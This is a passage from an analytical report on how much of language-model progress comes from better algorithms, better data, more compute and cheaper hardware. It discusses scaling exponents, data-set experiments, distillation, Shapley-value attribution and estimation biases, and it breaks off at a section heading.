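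Among transformers, most evidence still favours equal exponents. *Logarithmic-time Schedules for Scaling Language Models with Momentum* (2026) surveys published measurements and cites a steady 1.3x to 1.4x gain from the optimizers Muon and Shampoo over AdamW, with exponents of 0.049 to 0.051 for all three. On theoretical grounds, Liu and Gore (2026) argue in *Neural Scaling Universality* that general features of transformers make the reducible loss fall as N^(−1/3) with the number of parameters and as D^(−1/3) with data. At the best balance, parameters and data both grow as C^(1/2) with compute, so the loss falls as C^(−1/6). Changes to the architecture or data would then affect only the coefficients. Liu and Gore present this as a hypothesis that needs more testing and leave open whether a different kind of model could have better exponents.

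The strongest counterexample comes from Chen, Vegesna and colleagues (2026). In *How Model Growth, Recursion, and Boundary Operators Influence Scaling Exponents*, they started training with a shallower transformer and added layers partway through. This reduced the compute needed by a factor of 1.55 at 10^20 FLOP and 1.8 at 1.2 × 10^21 FLOP, and they project a factor of 2.7 at 10^25 FLOP. They tuned each architecture separately, and a model trained with eight times the compute of the largest run in their fit landed on the predicted curve. The LSTM comparison lacks such a check at large scale. But the gain grows by only about 1.1x for every tenfold increase in compute.

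The optimizer may matter too. Ramani and Jain (2026), in *On the Optimizer Dependence of Neural Scaling Laws*, found that the exponent for model size rose from about 0.12 to 0.31 when they replaced ordinary gradient descent with a more sophisticated method. They used a simplified mathematical model of learning, and it is unknown whether the result holds for large language models.

Much less is known about post-training. Reinforcement learning can reward correct answers only if a model sometimes produces them, so a very small model may learn almost nothing from it. Forethought thinks these methods probably work better at larger scale, but knows of no study that measures how their gain varies with compute.

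### Small developers and a halt in compute growth

If most of the gain appears only at large scale, the headline numbers greatly overstate how much small developers have benefited from better architectures. At around 10^19 FLOP, the Chinchilla correction gives no gain. The later changes to the transformer (1.33x) and mixture-of-experts (2x) multiply to about 2.7x, or less than 1.2x per year from 2017 to 2023.

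This calculation leaves out better data and learning from larger models. Both may have helped small developers a great deal, since Mertens and colleagues found that the compute needed for a low score on MMLU-Pro fell especially fast when they included small developers. Developers with limited budgets can also benefit from scale-dependent methods. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* notes that the final training run of the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 took 2.8 million chip-hours, while Meta's Llama 3.1 405B took 30.8 million on more powerful chips. DeepSeek-V3's most effective innovations work best at scale, so this smaller run was still large enough to benefit from them.

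If training compute stopped growing, the gains from existing scale-dependent methods would stop growing too, and further progress would have to come from new ideas or better data. Using the paper's first version, Forethought estimated that with compute fixed at 10^18 FLOP, the efficiency gain from 2017 to 2025 would be 155x instead of 21,400x, and efficiency would double about every 13 months instead of every 7. Almost all of the 155x gain comes from the switch to transformers, which can happen only once.

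Whether the gains depend on compute affects proposals to limit the size of training runs. One proposed international agreement would cap runs at 10^24 FLOP and also restrict research on algorithms, because its authors expect the compute needed for a given capability to fall 3x per year. At that rate, a run at the cap in five years would match a run today with 243 times as much compute. At the rate implied by Forethought's 155x, about 1.9x per year, the multiple would be about 23. At this slower rate, a cap would remain effective for longer and restricting research would be less necessary.

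The opposite policy, letting compute grow while holding back algorithms, looks harder. Forethought argues that scale-dependent improvements become easier to notice as training runs get larger. If nobody had discovered the transformer by 2026, even a poor version of it would beat an LSTM by a margin researchers could hardly miss.

Some evidence also suggests that progress can continue without much more training compute. In a February 2026 newsletter, Epoch AI observed that capabilities had improved over the previous year although training compute had grown little, and considered better data a more likely explanation than scale-dependent algorithms. Past rates of progress at fixed compute may also be a poor guide to what would happen if compute stopped growing at today's much larger scale, because methods that work only in large models may remain undiscovered.

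## How much of the gain comes from better data?

In the most direct test so far, improvements in public text data sets between 2019 and 2025 cut the compute needed for a given test score by a factor of 12, while published improvements in model designs and training methods cut it by a factor of 3.7. Both figures come from small models, and the balance may be different in large ones.

### Better text or a better learner?

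Most estimates of algorithmic progress can't separate better training methods from better data. In the formula that Ho and colleagues fitted, a method that learns twice as much from each token and text that is twice as informative would both count as a doubling of effective data. Even if their split between parameters and data were reliable, it wouldn't show that the data had improved.

Researchers can compare two datasets by training the same model separately on each, but loss is a poor way to judge the results. If each model predicts unseen text from its own dataset, the one with the more predictable dataset has an advantage. A dataset full of standard legal notices could give a low loss without teaching a model much. If both models predict the same text, the one trained on more similar text has an advantage.

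Data selection can also improve test scores without improving loss. Many developers train a classifier, a small program, to tell a set of high-quality documents from ordinary web pages, then keep the pages it scores highest. *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold* (2025) reports that training a model on these pages improves its results on practical tasks but doesn't necessarily improve its predictions of the high-quality documents. Training on the selected pages can even work better than training on the high-quality documents, because the classifier in effect also filters out the weaker documents in that set.

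Researchers usually compare data sets by benchmark scores. The result depends on which benchmark they use, because a developer can choose training text that resembles the test.

### The argument that most progress is data progress

The AI researcher Beren Millidge argues in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025) that much of what forecasters call algorithmic progress comes from better data. In this view, few recent changes to learning methods have had a large effect. The main exception is reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a program can check, and that also depends on having good problems. Alibaba's Qwen3 has nearly the same architecture and training setup as Meta's Llama 2 but performs far better. Millidge thinks matching Qwen3's performance by training on text like Llama 2's would take many orders of magnitude more compute.

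The essay attributes the difference mainly to a better match between the training text and the tests. Llama 2 was trained mostly on ordinary web pages, while Qwen3 was trained on large amounts of AI-written mathematics, code and multiple-choice questions. Millidge compares them to a child with no schooling and a child whose parents have prepared it for an exam since birth. Llama 2 may well be better at recalling obscure forum posts from 2008, but the tests don't cover them. If this is right, some of the measured progress comes from training for the tested skills rather than from learning everything with less compute.

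The comparison with Qwen3 is not a controlled test, because Qwen3's data set is also larger. Millidge says the argument comes from experience rather than detailed evidence, and notes that architecture and optimizer changes seemed to be contributing more by 2025.

AI companies' spending suggests that they consider data very valuable. Millidge puts the revenues of Scale AI and Surge AI, which supply training data, at about $1 billion each, mostly from large AI developers. According to Epoch AI's newsletter, OpenAI and Anthropic spend billions on data-related costs. Some of the money goes to doctors and other experts who write questions, answers and examples of their reasoning, and some goes to practice environments, such as close copies of shopping or travel websites, where agents learn to complete tasks. But spending doesn't show how much compute the data saves, and models may learn skills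 from expert data that they would never learn from more web text.

Millidge proposed settling the question by training a 2022 model design and a 2025 model design, each on both 2022 and 2025 data, with the same compute for every run.

### Crossing seven recipes with seven data sets

A public experiment from September 2026 came close to this proposal. The researchers chose one open model recipe and one public text collection for each year from 2019 to 2025. A recipe includes the architecture, optimizer, initial parameter values and learning-rate schedule. The recipes ranged from GPT-2 to OLMo-2, a fully open model. The collections ranged from OpenWebText, about 9 billion tokens from pages that Reddit users linked to and upvoted, to UltraFineWeb, a much larger collection built with a classifier that predicts which pages will improve a model.

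The researchers trained each of the 49 combinations once with 3.16 × 10^18 FLOP. To plot performance against compute, they used five budgets from 10^17 to 10^19 FLOP and at least three runs per point. At each budget, they varied the ratio of parameters to tokens and chose the ratio with the lowest loss on unseen text from the same collection. They could compare these losses because the text stayed the same. They then compared the models on OLMES, a set of ten fairly easy, mostly multiple-choice tests. All the models used GPT-2's tokenizer and the same context length.

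| Change from 2019 to 2025 | Total compute saving | Saving per year |
|---|---|---|
| Newer data | 12.0x | 1.5x |
| Newer model recipe | 3.7x | 1.24x |
| Both, if the gains multiply | 44x | 1.9x |
| Both, measured together | about 15x | 1.57x |

If the gains multiply, data accounts for ln 12/ln 44, or about 65%, of the total on a logarithmic scale. However, comparing the complete 2019 combination directly with the complete 2025 one gave a gain of only 1.57x per year, or about 15x over the whole period. The gains therefore overlap, as they did when Gundlach and colleagues combined changes to the transformer.

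This makes the share from data less certain. If both separate gains start from the 2019 combination, changing the data first saves 12x and leaves only about 1.25x for the recipe, while changing the recipe first saves 3.7x and leaves about 4x for the data. Data accounts for 92% of the logarithmic gain in the first order and 52% in the second.

The researchers concluded that the two kinds of improvement were mostly independent, because adding one effect for the recipe and one for the data explained 88% of the variance in scores across the 49 combinations. This is consistent with the overlap in compute savings, since effects that add in test scores multiply in compute only if every tenfold increase in compute raises the score by the same amount. The 88% also describes the whole grid at a single budget, with one run per combination, and is weak evidence about any particular pair.

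Newer datasets and recipes did not always do better. The Pile, which includes patents, legal opinions, code and scientific papers, did much worse than the older OpenWebText. The researchers think this is because OLMES mostly tests knowledge found in ordinary English web pages. A test of programming or law might have favoured The Pile. At the largest budget, the GPT-NeoX recipe also did worse than GPT-2's, though it had a lower loss on a collection of educational web pages.

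The total of 1.57x per year is about half Ho and colleagues' rate of roughly 3x. The experiment excluded better tokenizers and longer contexts, and it was too small to capture gains that appear only at scale. It also didn't test expert-written or AI-written text, because most of the data collections were selections from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. The researchers tuned little besides the learning rate, and they consider the gains from model recipes more uncertain than their error bars show.

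### How much do data sets differ?

An older series of experiments held the training recipe fixed and changed only the data. Li, Fang and colleagues (2024) created *DataComp-LM*, a public contest in which participants select training text from 240 trillion tokens of web pages. The organisers supply the training code and the 53 tests used to evaluate the models. They also ran 416 experiments to build a strong entry of their own, DCLM-Baseline.

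Better software for extracting text from web pages raised the average score on 22 core tests by at least 2.5 points, but filtering the text with a classifier mattered most. For models with 7 billion parameters, scores on MMLU, a multi-subject exam, ranged from 35% to 44% depending on the details of the filter. A simple classifier that looks at pairs of neighbouring words worked best, while human judgements of quality were of little use for choosing training text.

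A 7-billion-parameter model trained on 280 billion tokens from DCLM-Baseline scored 5 percentage points higher on MMLU than Llama 2 7B, with 7x less compute. When trained on 2.6 trillion tokens, it scored 64%, compared with 66% for Llama 3 8B, which took 6.6x more compute. Gundlach and colleagues describe the DCLM-Baseline paper as claiming a 10x gain. They also note that most older web data sets in the study are within 3x of one another at 10^20 to 10^22 FLOP, so they allowed only 3x for data in their total.

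The comparisons with Llama are less controlled than those within the contest, because Meta used its own recipes. They can also make a small difference in quality look like a large reduction in compute, because Meta deliberately trained Llama 3 8B far beyond the most efficient number of tokens, where extra compute helps little. For a model with 7 billion parameters, the Chinchilla formula predicts that going from 2.6 to 15 trillion tokens lowers the loss only from 2.01 to 1.96.

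*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* gives a rough estimate from another case. Nanochat, a small open model, matches GPT-2 on the core tests from DataComp-LM but costs about $73 to train, compared with roughly $43,000 for GPT-2 seven years earlier. The essay suggests that this 600-fold saving could consist of 6x from cheaper hardware, 2.5x from using the chips better, 5x from better learning methods and 8x from better data. The last two multiply to 40x, close to the 44x in the table, but the factors were chosen to fit the known total, not measured.

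### Does better data matter as much in large models?

DataComp-LM provides some evidence that small experiments can show which ways of selecting data will work best for larger models. Ten selection methods ranked in much the same order when tested on its smallest models, trained with 2 × 10^19 FLOP, as on models trained with almost 300 times as much compute (a correlation of 0.84). The size of the compute savings could still change with scale, even if the ranking doesn't.

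There are two reasons to expect filtering to help less as models grow. First, small models have little capacity, and poor text uses some that they need for other things, while large models can learn from good text even when it is mixed with poor text. Second, large models need far more text, and a strict filter leaves so little that developers have to repeat it many times.

In *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026) trained models of different sizes, for different lengths of time, on a random sample of 670 million tokens from Common Crawl and on five filtered versions of it. The unfiltered sample gave the worst results at low compute, but for models with at least 330 million parameters it gave the best results after enough training. Large models even benefited from extra documents with shuffled words, perhaps because such documents still show which words belong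 to the same topic.

The amount of compute at which filtering stops helping grows quickly with the amount of available text. For all 240 trillion tokens in the DataComp-LM pool, Mohri and colleagues predict that unfiltered text would beat a standard filter at around 10^30 FLOP, about 2,000 times the compute of the largest known training run. Filtering should therefore still help today's developers, though probably less than it helps small models. Mohri and colleagues tested only dense transformers. *Data Scarcity and Model Sparsity* (2026) found that repeating text starts to hurt mixture-of-experts models sooner than dense ones. In its experiments, training once on all the unfiltered text worked better than repeating strictly filtered text, and a moderate filter probably worked better than either.

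The size of a collection has the opposite effect on the measured gain. OpenWebText has enough text for an efficient run at 10^19 FLOP, which needs about 6 billion tokens. An efficient run at 10^24 FLOP needs about 1.8 trillion, so a developer would have to go through OpenWebText 200 times. Newer collections would have a big advantage at that scale just because they contain more text. The 12x gain could therefore be too high or too low for large models.

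The 3.7x for model recipes has a different limitation. The September 2026 paper notes that much research on models makes it possible to use more compute instead of reducing the amount needed. Changes that keep large runs stable or within the chips' memory may save no compute at 10^19 FLOP, where an older recipe still works, but be essential at 10^25 FLOP.

### The hidden compute in distillation and synthetic data

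Some data improvements seem to take little compute because much of the compute was spent on another model. In distillation, a student model learns to match the probabilities that a larger teacher model assigns to possible answers. These probabilities contain more information than the correct answer alone, since they also show which wrong answers are nearly right. With synthetic data, the student trains on text that another model wrote. In both cases, analysts usually count only the compute used to train the student.

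A well-known example is DistilBERT, a smaller version of the language model BERT. *DistilBERT, a distilled version of BERT* (Sanh, Debut and colleagues, 2019) reports that the smaller model kept 97% of BERT's score on a set of language tests with 40% fewer parameters. According to Epoch AI's newsletter, training it took only 3% of the compute used for BERT, but this figure appears to come from a comparison with RoBERTa, a later model that took much more compute to train. The table takes the training times for DistilBERT and RoBERTa from the DistilBERT paper, and the time for BERT from *Energy and Policy Considerations for Deep Learning in NLP* (2019). All three models were trained on Nvidia V100 chips.

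| Model | Chips | Hours | Chip-hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| DistilBERT | 8 | about 90 | 720 |
| BERT (base version) | 64 | 79 | 5,056 |
| RoBERTa | 1,024 | 24 | 24,576 |

DistilBERT took about 3% of RoBERTa's chip-hours to train but 14% of BERT's, so the reduction relative to BERT is 7x, rather than the 30x to 40x that the newsletter suggests. Counting the training of its teacher, BERT, the total is 5,776 chip-hours, 14% more than training BERT alone. DistilBERT also started with a copy of every second layer of BERT. When it started from random values instead, its score fell by 3.7 points, more than the 2.5-point gap between DistilBERT and BERT.

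Distillation saves compute if the teacher already exists or has other uses. If ten students of this kind shared one teacher, each would account for about 1,230 chip-hours, a quarter of BERT's total. *Distillation Scaling Laws* (Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues, 2025) studied this tradeoff with models from 143 million to 12.6 billion parameters. Distillation was more efficient than ordinary training only up to a certain amount of student compute, and only if the developer didn't have to train a teacher for that one student. With enough data or compute, ordinary training reached at least as low a loss. A better teacher could produce a worse student if the student was too weak to imitate it.

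Synthetic data can add uncounted compute even when the teacher model already exists. Suppose a model with 100 billion parameters writes a trillion tokens, and a model with 10 billion parameters trains on them once. Writing the text takes 2 × 10^23 FLOP, at 2 FLOP per parameter per token. Training the student takes 6 × 10^22 FLOP, at 6 FLOP per parameter per token. An analyst who counts only the student's training misses more than three-quarters of the total, even excluding the compute used to train the teacher.

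Counting only the student model's compute is right for a company catching up with the help of someone else's model. It overstates the gain for the whole industry, or for a developer that trains its own teacher, because it leaves out the teacher's compute. The problem may affect leading models too. Anson Ho thinks there is some chance that OpenAI distilled part of o3 from GPT-4.5.

However, the uncounted compute of teacher models probably doesn't explain most of the measured progress, because Ho, Denain and colleagues' estimate of 6x per year excludes the distilled models they could identify.

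## How much of AI progress is due to algorithms, and how much to compute and hardware?

Since 2012, growth in compute has probably contributed somewhat more to progress in language models than better algorithms and data have. The shares depend on the period, the models compared and how analysts divide gains that require both. Most of the growth in compute came from higher spending rather than cheaper computation.

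### Shares of growth in effective compute

The simplest way to divide the credit between algorithms and compute is to compare their growth rates. Effective compute is training compute multiplied by the gain from better methods, so the doublings of the two factors add. Ho and colleagues extrapolate that algorithms contributed a factor of 22,000 between 2014 and 2023, while training compute grew about a million-fold. Effective compute therefore grew 22-billion-fold, or about 34 doublings, of which roughly 14 (42%) came from algorithms and 20 (58%) from compute.

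Ho and colleagues put compute's share slightly higher, at just under two-thirds. But their figure of million-fold growth in compute seems too high. They base it on compute doubling every six months, which gives only about 260,000-fold growth over nine years. With the lower figure, compute's share is 56%.

The same calculation works with current rates. According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), training compute for leading language models has grown 5x per year since 2020. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives the same rate for compute and 2x to 6x per year for algorithms. The table also includes the best guess of 10x per year from Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, and 50x, the top of its 80% interval.

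| Gain from algorithms per year | Growth of effective compute per year | Algorithms' share |
|---|---|---|
| 2x | 10x | 30% |
| 3x | 15x | 41% |
| 6x | 30x | 53% |
| 10x | 50x | 59% |
| 50x | 250x | 71% |

Algorithms account for more than half of AI progress only if they improve by more than 5x per year. Some of the higher estimates measure catch-up progress and may overstate algorithms' contribution at the frontier.

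The growth rate of compute is also uncertain, because the largest training runs don't always produce the best models. According to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025), most of the best models in the two and a half years after GPT-4 used less than three times its training compute, which is growth of less than 1.6x per year. At that rate, algorithmic progress of 3x per year would account for over 70% of the growth in effective compute.

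Merali (2025), in *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity*, applied similar accounting to people's work. More than 500 consultants, data analysts and managers did professional tasks, most of them using one of 13 language models. Time per task fell by about 8% for each year later a model was released, and by about 6% for each tenfold increase in training compute. Compute grew about 6.1x per year in the sample, so it explained 4.8 percentage points of the 8.3-point annual reduction. Merali attributes the rest to algorithms. The split between compute and algorithms is 56% to 44% in the abstract and 58% to 42% in the discussion.

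This split is weak evidence. The estimated effect of compute is so imprecise that, even if compute had no effect, chance would produce an estimate this large about 31% of the time. Merali also didn't adjust the estimate for release date. Since newer models tend to have both more compute and better algorithms, compute's share probably includes some of the effect of algorithms. The remainder also includes other influences, such as users getting better at working with AI.

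### Shapley values

Growth rates measure how much each factor increased, but not how much it improved the results. To divide an improvement in accuracy or loss among the factors, researchers use Shapley values, a method from game theory for sharing the gains from cooperation. A factor's Shapley value is the improvement from adding it, averaged over every order in which the factors could be added.

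Suppose that a model gets these scores on a test:

| | Old algorithms | New algorithms |
|---|---|---|
| Little compute | 20% | 30% |
| Much compute | 50% | 80% |

The total improvement is 60 percentage points. If the developer adds compute first, compute contributes 30 points and the new algorithms then contribute another 30. If the new algorithms come first, they contribute 10 points and compute contributes 50. Averaging the two orders gives compute 40 points and algorithms 20, or 67% and 33% of the total. With three factors, the method averages over all six possible orders.

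Erdil and Besiroglu applied this method to their formula for image classifiers. In most of their comparisons, algorithms account for 25–70% of the improvement in accuracy, compute for 30–55%, and data for 10–30%. For language models, Ho and colleagues attribute 60–95% of the improvement to compute (larger models and more data) and 5–40% to algorithms. The table shows some of the comparisons behind these ranges.

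| Older and newer model | Algorithms | More compute (images) or parameters (text) | More data |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Images** | | | |
| AlexNet to ResNet-50 | 65% | 35% | none |
| AlexNet to ViT-e | 42% | 44% | 15% |
| ResNeXt-101 to BiT-L | 25% | 50% | 25% |
| **Text** | | | |
| Recurrent network (2012) to LSTM (2016) | 41% | 13% | 47% |
| Recurrent network (2012) to GPT-3 | 19% | 49% | 32% |
| Transformer (2018) to GPT-2 | 5% | 49% | 46% |

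The shares vary because developers increased different inputs at different times. AlexNet and ResNet-50 trained on the same number of images, so data explains none of the difference between them. Later image classifiers used far more images and compute, which left a smaller share for algorithms. Ho and colleagues likewise think algorithms' share of progress in language models fell because spending on compute accelerated, not because algorithmic progress slowed.

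The share of progress attributed to algorithms also depends on the time between two models, because both formulas treat the quality of algorithms as a function of publication date. GPT-2 came out only a few months after the 2018 transformer in the table, so the formulas can attribute very little of the improvement to algorithms, whatever OpenAI actually changed. A Shapley value divides up a formula's predictions, so any error in the formula also affects the Shapley value.

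Mertens and colleagues used the method to study a different question, why language models differ from one another. Across all 809 models, training compute explains 32% of the variation in MMLU-Pro scores, and lasting differences between developers explain 14%. Progress shared by all developers explains less than 10%, and nearly half of the variation is specific to individual models. Compute matters more at the frontier, where its share of the best model's performance rose from 77% for Llama 2 70B to 88% for GPT-4.5.

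### When each factor makes the other more valuable

In the example above, more compute alone adds 30 points and better algorithms alone add 10. The other 20 points appear only when the developer has both. The Shapley method gives half of them to each factor, which is a reasonable convention but not a measurement of cause and effect. Algorithms therefore get credit for 20 points. They would have added only 10 without more compute, but removing them from the final model would subtract 30.

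The transformer's advantage over older networks grows with scale, so part of its gain depends on compute. Erdil and Besiroglu describe an experiment by the researcher Andrej Karpathy, who updated a 1989 network for reading handwritten digits. Modern training methods more than halved its error rate without extra compute or data. But a miniature transformer with the same compute as the 1989 network performed poorly, which suggests that an innovation essential today could have looked worthless when compute was scarce.

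Better algorithms can also lead developers to buy more compute. When progress is split between algorithms and compute by their growth rates, the resulting larger training runs count entirely as compute. Ho and colleagues suggest that the transformer made it easier to use large amounts of compute productively, in which case its measured gain would understate its contribution.

### GPT-5

GPT-5 is a good test of these methods because it was better than GPT-4.5 at many tasks, even though OpenAI probably trained it with less compute. Each earlier generation of GPT used about 100 times as much training compute as the one before. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* calculates that GPT-5 would have needed 10^27 FLOP of pretraining to continue this trend.

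Epoch AI attributes the reversal to post-training. Until recently, developers typically used about 100 times more compute for pretraining than for post-training. The methods behind reasoning models, developed around September 2024, made extra post-training much more useful and let developers reach the same performance with roughly a tenth of the pretraining compute. In Epoch AI's illustration, a developer could replace $200 million of pretraining and $2 million of ordinary post-training with $20 million of pretraining and $2 million of post-training that uses the new methods.

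Splitting progress by growth rates gives strange results when training compute falls. If a developer halves training compute and effective compute still doubles, algorithms must have contributed a factor of 4. Their share of the growth is log 4/log 2, or 200%, and compute's share is −100%. The calculation is correct, but a reader could take it to mean that compute held the model back.

GPT-5 probably took more total compute than GPT-4.5, because OpenAI also needed compute for experiments. Epoch AI estimates from projections that the company's spending on research and training compute rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to $9 billion in 2025. Some of the "algorithmic" gain in the final run came from compute that OpenAI used to find and test better methods. GPT-5's total would be higher still if a larger model had written training data for it.

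The case also shows why algorithms don't simply replace compute. OpenAI could presumably have made a better model by applying the new post-training to GPT-4.5, but Epoch AI thinks this would have taken more time, experiments and data than the company had. By one estimate, developers were increasing post-training compute tenfold every four months. They could sustain that pace only while post-training was a small part of the total, so Epoch AI expected GPT-6 to use more training compute than GPT-4.5.

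### What hardware contributed

The cost of a training run depends on more than the number of operations:

cost = operations × price per operation at peak speed / utilization

Utilization is the fraction of a chip's peak speed that a training run achieves. Chips lose time when they wait for data from memory or other chips. For example, suppose a run needs 10^25 FLOP and a chip with a peak speed of 10^15 FLOP per second costs $2 per hour. At 40% utilization, the run takes about 7 million chip-hours and costs about $14 million. Halving either the number of operations or the hourly price would halve the cost, and raising utilization to 50% would cut it by a fifth. A FLOP-based estimate of algorithmic progress includes only the reduction in operations.

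Cheaper computation explains a fairly small part of recent growth in training compute. According to Epoch AI's figures, the cost of training leading models grows 3.5x per year and their compute grows 5x. Computation per dollar therefore grows about 1.4x per year, close to the 1.49x annual improvement in chip performance per dollar since 2023. On a logarithmic scale, higher spending accounts for 78% of the growth in compute and cheaper computation for 22%.

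Combining these rates with algorithmic progress gives a three-way split:

| Gain from algorithms per year | Algorithms | Higher spending | Cheaper computation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3x | 41% | 46% | 13% |
| 10x | 59% | 32% | 9% |

Some of the higher spending paid for longer training rather than more chips. Epoch AI estimates that longer runs contributed about a third of the growth in training compute since 2018. It also estimates that runs longer than about nine months are probably not worthwhile.

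Hardware looks more important in other comparisons. Tom Adamczewski, cited by Erdil and Besiroglu, analyzed chess programs and found hardware about twice as important as software. *Progress in Artificial Intelligence and its Determinants* (2025) compares computing resources with human research work and concludes that Moore's law was the dominant factor in AI progress. For small language models, Gundlach and colleagues estimate that better algorithms may have reduced the compute needed by only about 20x at 10^16 FLOP, less than the 32x gain from Moore's law over ten years.

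### Algorithms designed for chips

Researchers choose algorithms partly for how well they run on the available chips. Graphics processors (GPUs) are fastest when they do many identical calculations at once, especially multiplications of large, dense matrices. Transformers use more of a GPU's capacity than traditional recurrent networks do, because they process the tokens of a training text in parallel and most of their work is matrix multiplication. This gain is separate from any reduction in the number of operations needed.

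FlashAttention makes transformers faster without changing what they calculate. Attention computes a score for every pair of tokens, so a text of 8,000 tokens needs a table of 64 million scores. Older software wrote this table to the chip's main memory and read it back, which left the chip idle much of the time. FlashAttention divides the table into blocks that fit in a small, fast memory, processes them one at a time and keeps running totals, so it never stores the whole table. During training it recalculates some values instead of storing them, which takes slightly more operations but less time overall.

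Developers also save time by using less precise numbers. A 16-bit number takes half as much memory as a 32-bit one, and Nvidia's H100 can do about twice as many 8-bit operations per second as 16-bit ones. Rounding errors can make training unstable, so developers rescale the numbers and keep sensitive calculations at higher precision. The benefit requires chips with circuits for these formats as well as training methods that work at lower precision.

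Mixture-of-experts models save operations but put more load on the connections between chips. Developers usually spread the experts over many chips, so each token's data has to travel to the right experts and back in every mixture-of-experts layer. If this design halves the operations but waiting for data reduces chip utilization from 40% to 25%, training is only 1.25x faster, not 2x. Fast connections and the design of the model can both recover some of the difference. DeepSeek-V3, for example, sends each token to experts on at most four machines.

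### The hardware lottery

Researchers who favour methods that suit existing chips may neglect better ones that don't. *The Hardware Lottery* (Hooker, 2020) introduced that term for cases in which an idea succeeds because it suits the available hardware and software, not because it is better than the alternatives. Good ideas can then look like failures for years. Hooker expects the problem to grow as chips become more specialized, because trying anything unusual becomes more expensive.

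Graph neural networks provide some evidence for this. They pass information only between connected items, such as bonded atoms in a molecule. *Transformers are Graph Neural Networks* (2025) argues that a transformer is a special case in which every token is connected to every other. A graph network with fewer connections needs fewer calculations, but GPUs handle irregular connections poorly, and training it on current hardware is orders of magnitude slower than training a transformer.

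Software can reinforce the advantage. State-space models process text by updating a compact running memory instead of comparing all pairs of tokens. *Scaling State-Space Models on Multiple GPUs with Tensor Parallelism* (2026) reports that most mature tools for running a model on several GPUs were built around transformers, while earlier work on speeding up state-space models covered only single GPUs. *The Giant Hippocampus* (2026) describes a feedback loop in which a design that runs well attracts more investment and better tools, which make it run even better.

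*The Giant Hippocampus* acknowledges that none of this proves a better alternative to the transformer lost. Transformers also beat LSTMs when Gundlach and colleagues compare them by FLOP, which is the strongest evidence against a pure hardware explanation. This comparison removes the direct advantage of running faster on a GPU, but not the indirect advantage of years of research on how to design, tune and scale transformers. A fair test would need similar effort on both designs.

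The hardware lottery can also speed up progress. *Beyond Moore's Law* (2025) gives the example of AlexNet, whose success depended on GPUs and drew researchers to methods that were already practical. Hardware can change too, and *First Tragedy, then Parse* (2023) recommends writing algorithms for promising kinds of chips before they are widely available, which would also give manufacturers a reason to build them.

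### Missed gains and double counting

The table shows how several improvements affect the cost of training. The last column is for estimates that directly count the operations in a run.

| Improvement | Operations | Utilization | Peak speed per dollar | FLOP-based estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Better optimizer | Fewer | Similar | Same | Includes the gain |
| FlashAttention | Slightly more | Higher | Same | Misses the gain |
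| 8-bit arithmetic | Same | Often lower | Higher | Misses the gain |
| Mixture-of-experts | Fewer | Often lower | Same | Can overstate the gain |

It is easy to credit compute alone for progress that also depends on software connecting many chips. Tensor parallelism divides individual matrix multiplications among chips, and pipeline parallelism gives each group of chips different layers of the model. Neither reduces the number of operations, but developers couldn't train today's largest models without such methods, so a split by growth rates counts their contribution as more compute.

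Analysts who combine algorithmic progress with hardware trends can count the same gain twice. *GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI automation, combines FLOP per dollar and algorithmic efficiency into a single measure of effective compute. This works only if each gain is counted in just one of them.

Estimates based on prices already include the effect of cheaper hardware. In the study of token prices described earlier, the cost of reaching a given science score with the best-value open models fell by 4.6x per year, or 3.2x after adjusting for cheaper hardware. Multiplying 4.6x by the assumed hardware improvement of about 1.4x would give 6.6x, but this would count the hardware improvement twice.

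Speed records have a similar problem. The NanoGPT speedrun always uses the same type of chip, but some of its gains come from less precise arithmetic. A hardware trend that compares each new chip at its fastest number format may also count those gains.

Even an estimate in FLOP can accidentally include gains from faster software. When a paper doesn't report enough detail to count operations, Erdil and Besiroglu multiply training time by the chips' peak speed and an assumed utilization, often 30%. If better software raises the true utilization to 45%, the same number of operations takes a third less time, and an analyst who still assumes 30% would wrongly conclude that the new method needs a third fewer operations.

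## How wrong could the estimates be?

Published ranges for the rate of algorithmic progress in language models run from about 1.1x to 300x per year, by Epoch AI's count. Over five years, the compute needed to reach a given level of performance would fall by a factor of 1.6 at the low end and more than two trillion at the high end. At 300x per year, a model that takes 10^25 FLOP to train today could be matched in five years with less than a hundredth of a second of training on a single H100 chip, so that rate can't last. The central estimates could also be well off, because most of the published intervals cover only the uncertainty from which models were sampled, and not errors that push the estimates in a particular direction.

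### Laboratories with different algorithms

Ho and colleagues assumed that the quality of algorithms depends only on the publication date, which would mean that Anthropic, xAI and university researchers all had equally good algorithms in 2025. Whitfill showed that this simplification biases the estimated rate if developers with better algorithms tend to use either more or less compute than others.

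Suppose a model's score rises by one point each time its effective compute doubles. Each year, algorithms become twice as efficient and every laboratory quadruples its compute, so scores rise by three points, one from algorithms and two from compute. A large laboratory always uses 16 times as much compute as a small one, which is worth four points. An analyst knows only the scores, compute and dates. The analyst estimates the value of compute by comparing the two laboratories within the same year, then attributes the rest of the yearly rise to algorithms.

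| Large laboratory's algorithms | Gap in scores | Apparent value of doubling compute | Apparent algorithmic progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Twice as efficient as the small one's | 5 points | 1.25 points | 1.3x per year |
| Equally efficient | 4 points | 1 point | 2x per year (correct) |
| Half as efficient | 3 points | 0.75 points | 4x per year |

In the first row, growth in compute seems to explain 2.5 of the three points. The remaining half point is equivalent to only 0.4 doublings of compute, or 1.3x. In the last row, the large laboratory uses compute to make up for poor methods, so compute looks less useful than it is and the estimate of algorithmic progress is too high.

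Whitfill proved that the bias has this pattern under fairly mild conditions, but its direction in real data is unclear. Companies with the largest data sets may also have the best engineers, which would make the published rate too low. But a company with much better algorithms can lead the market with a modest training run and has less reason to pay for a huge one, which would make the rate too high.

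Whitfill took the real dates and data set sizes from Ho and colleagues' study and simulated losses with a true rate of progress of 45% per year. The usual method gave estimates of 16.5% per year when the correlation between data set size and the quality of algorithms was 0.5, and 93% when it was −0.5. These numbers depend on how much laboratories are assumed to differ, and Whitfill advises against taking them too seriously.

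### Is the published rate nine times too high?

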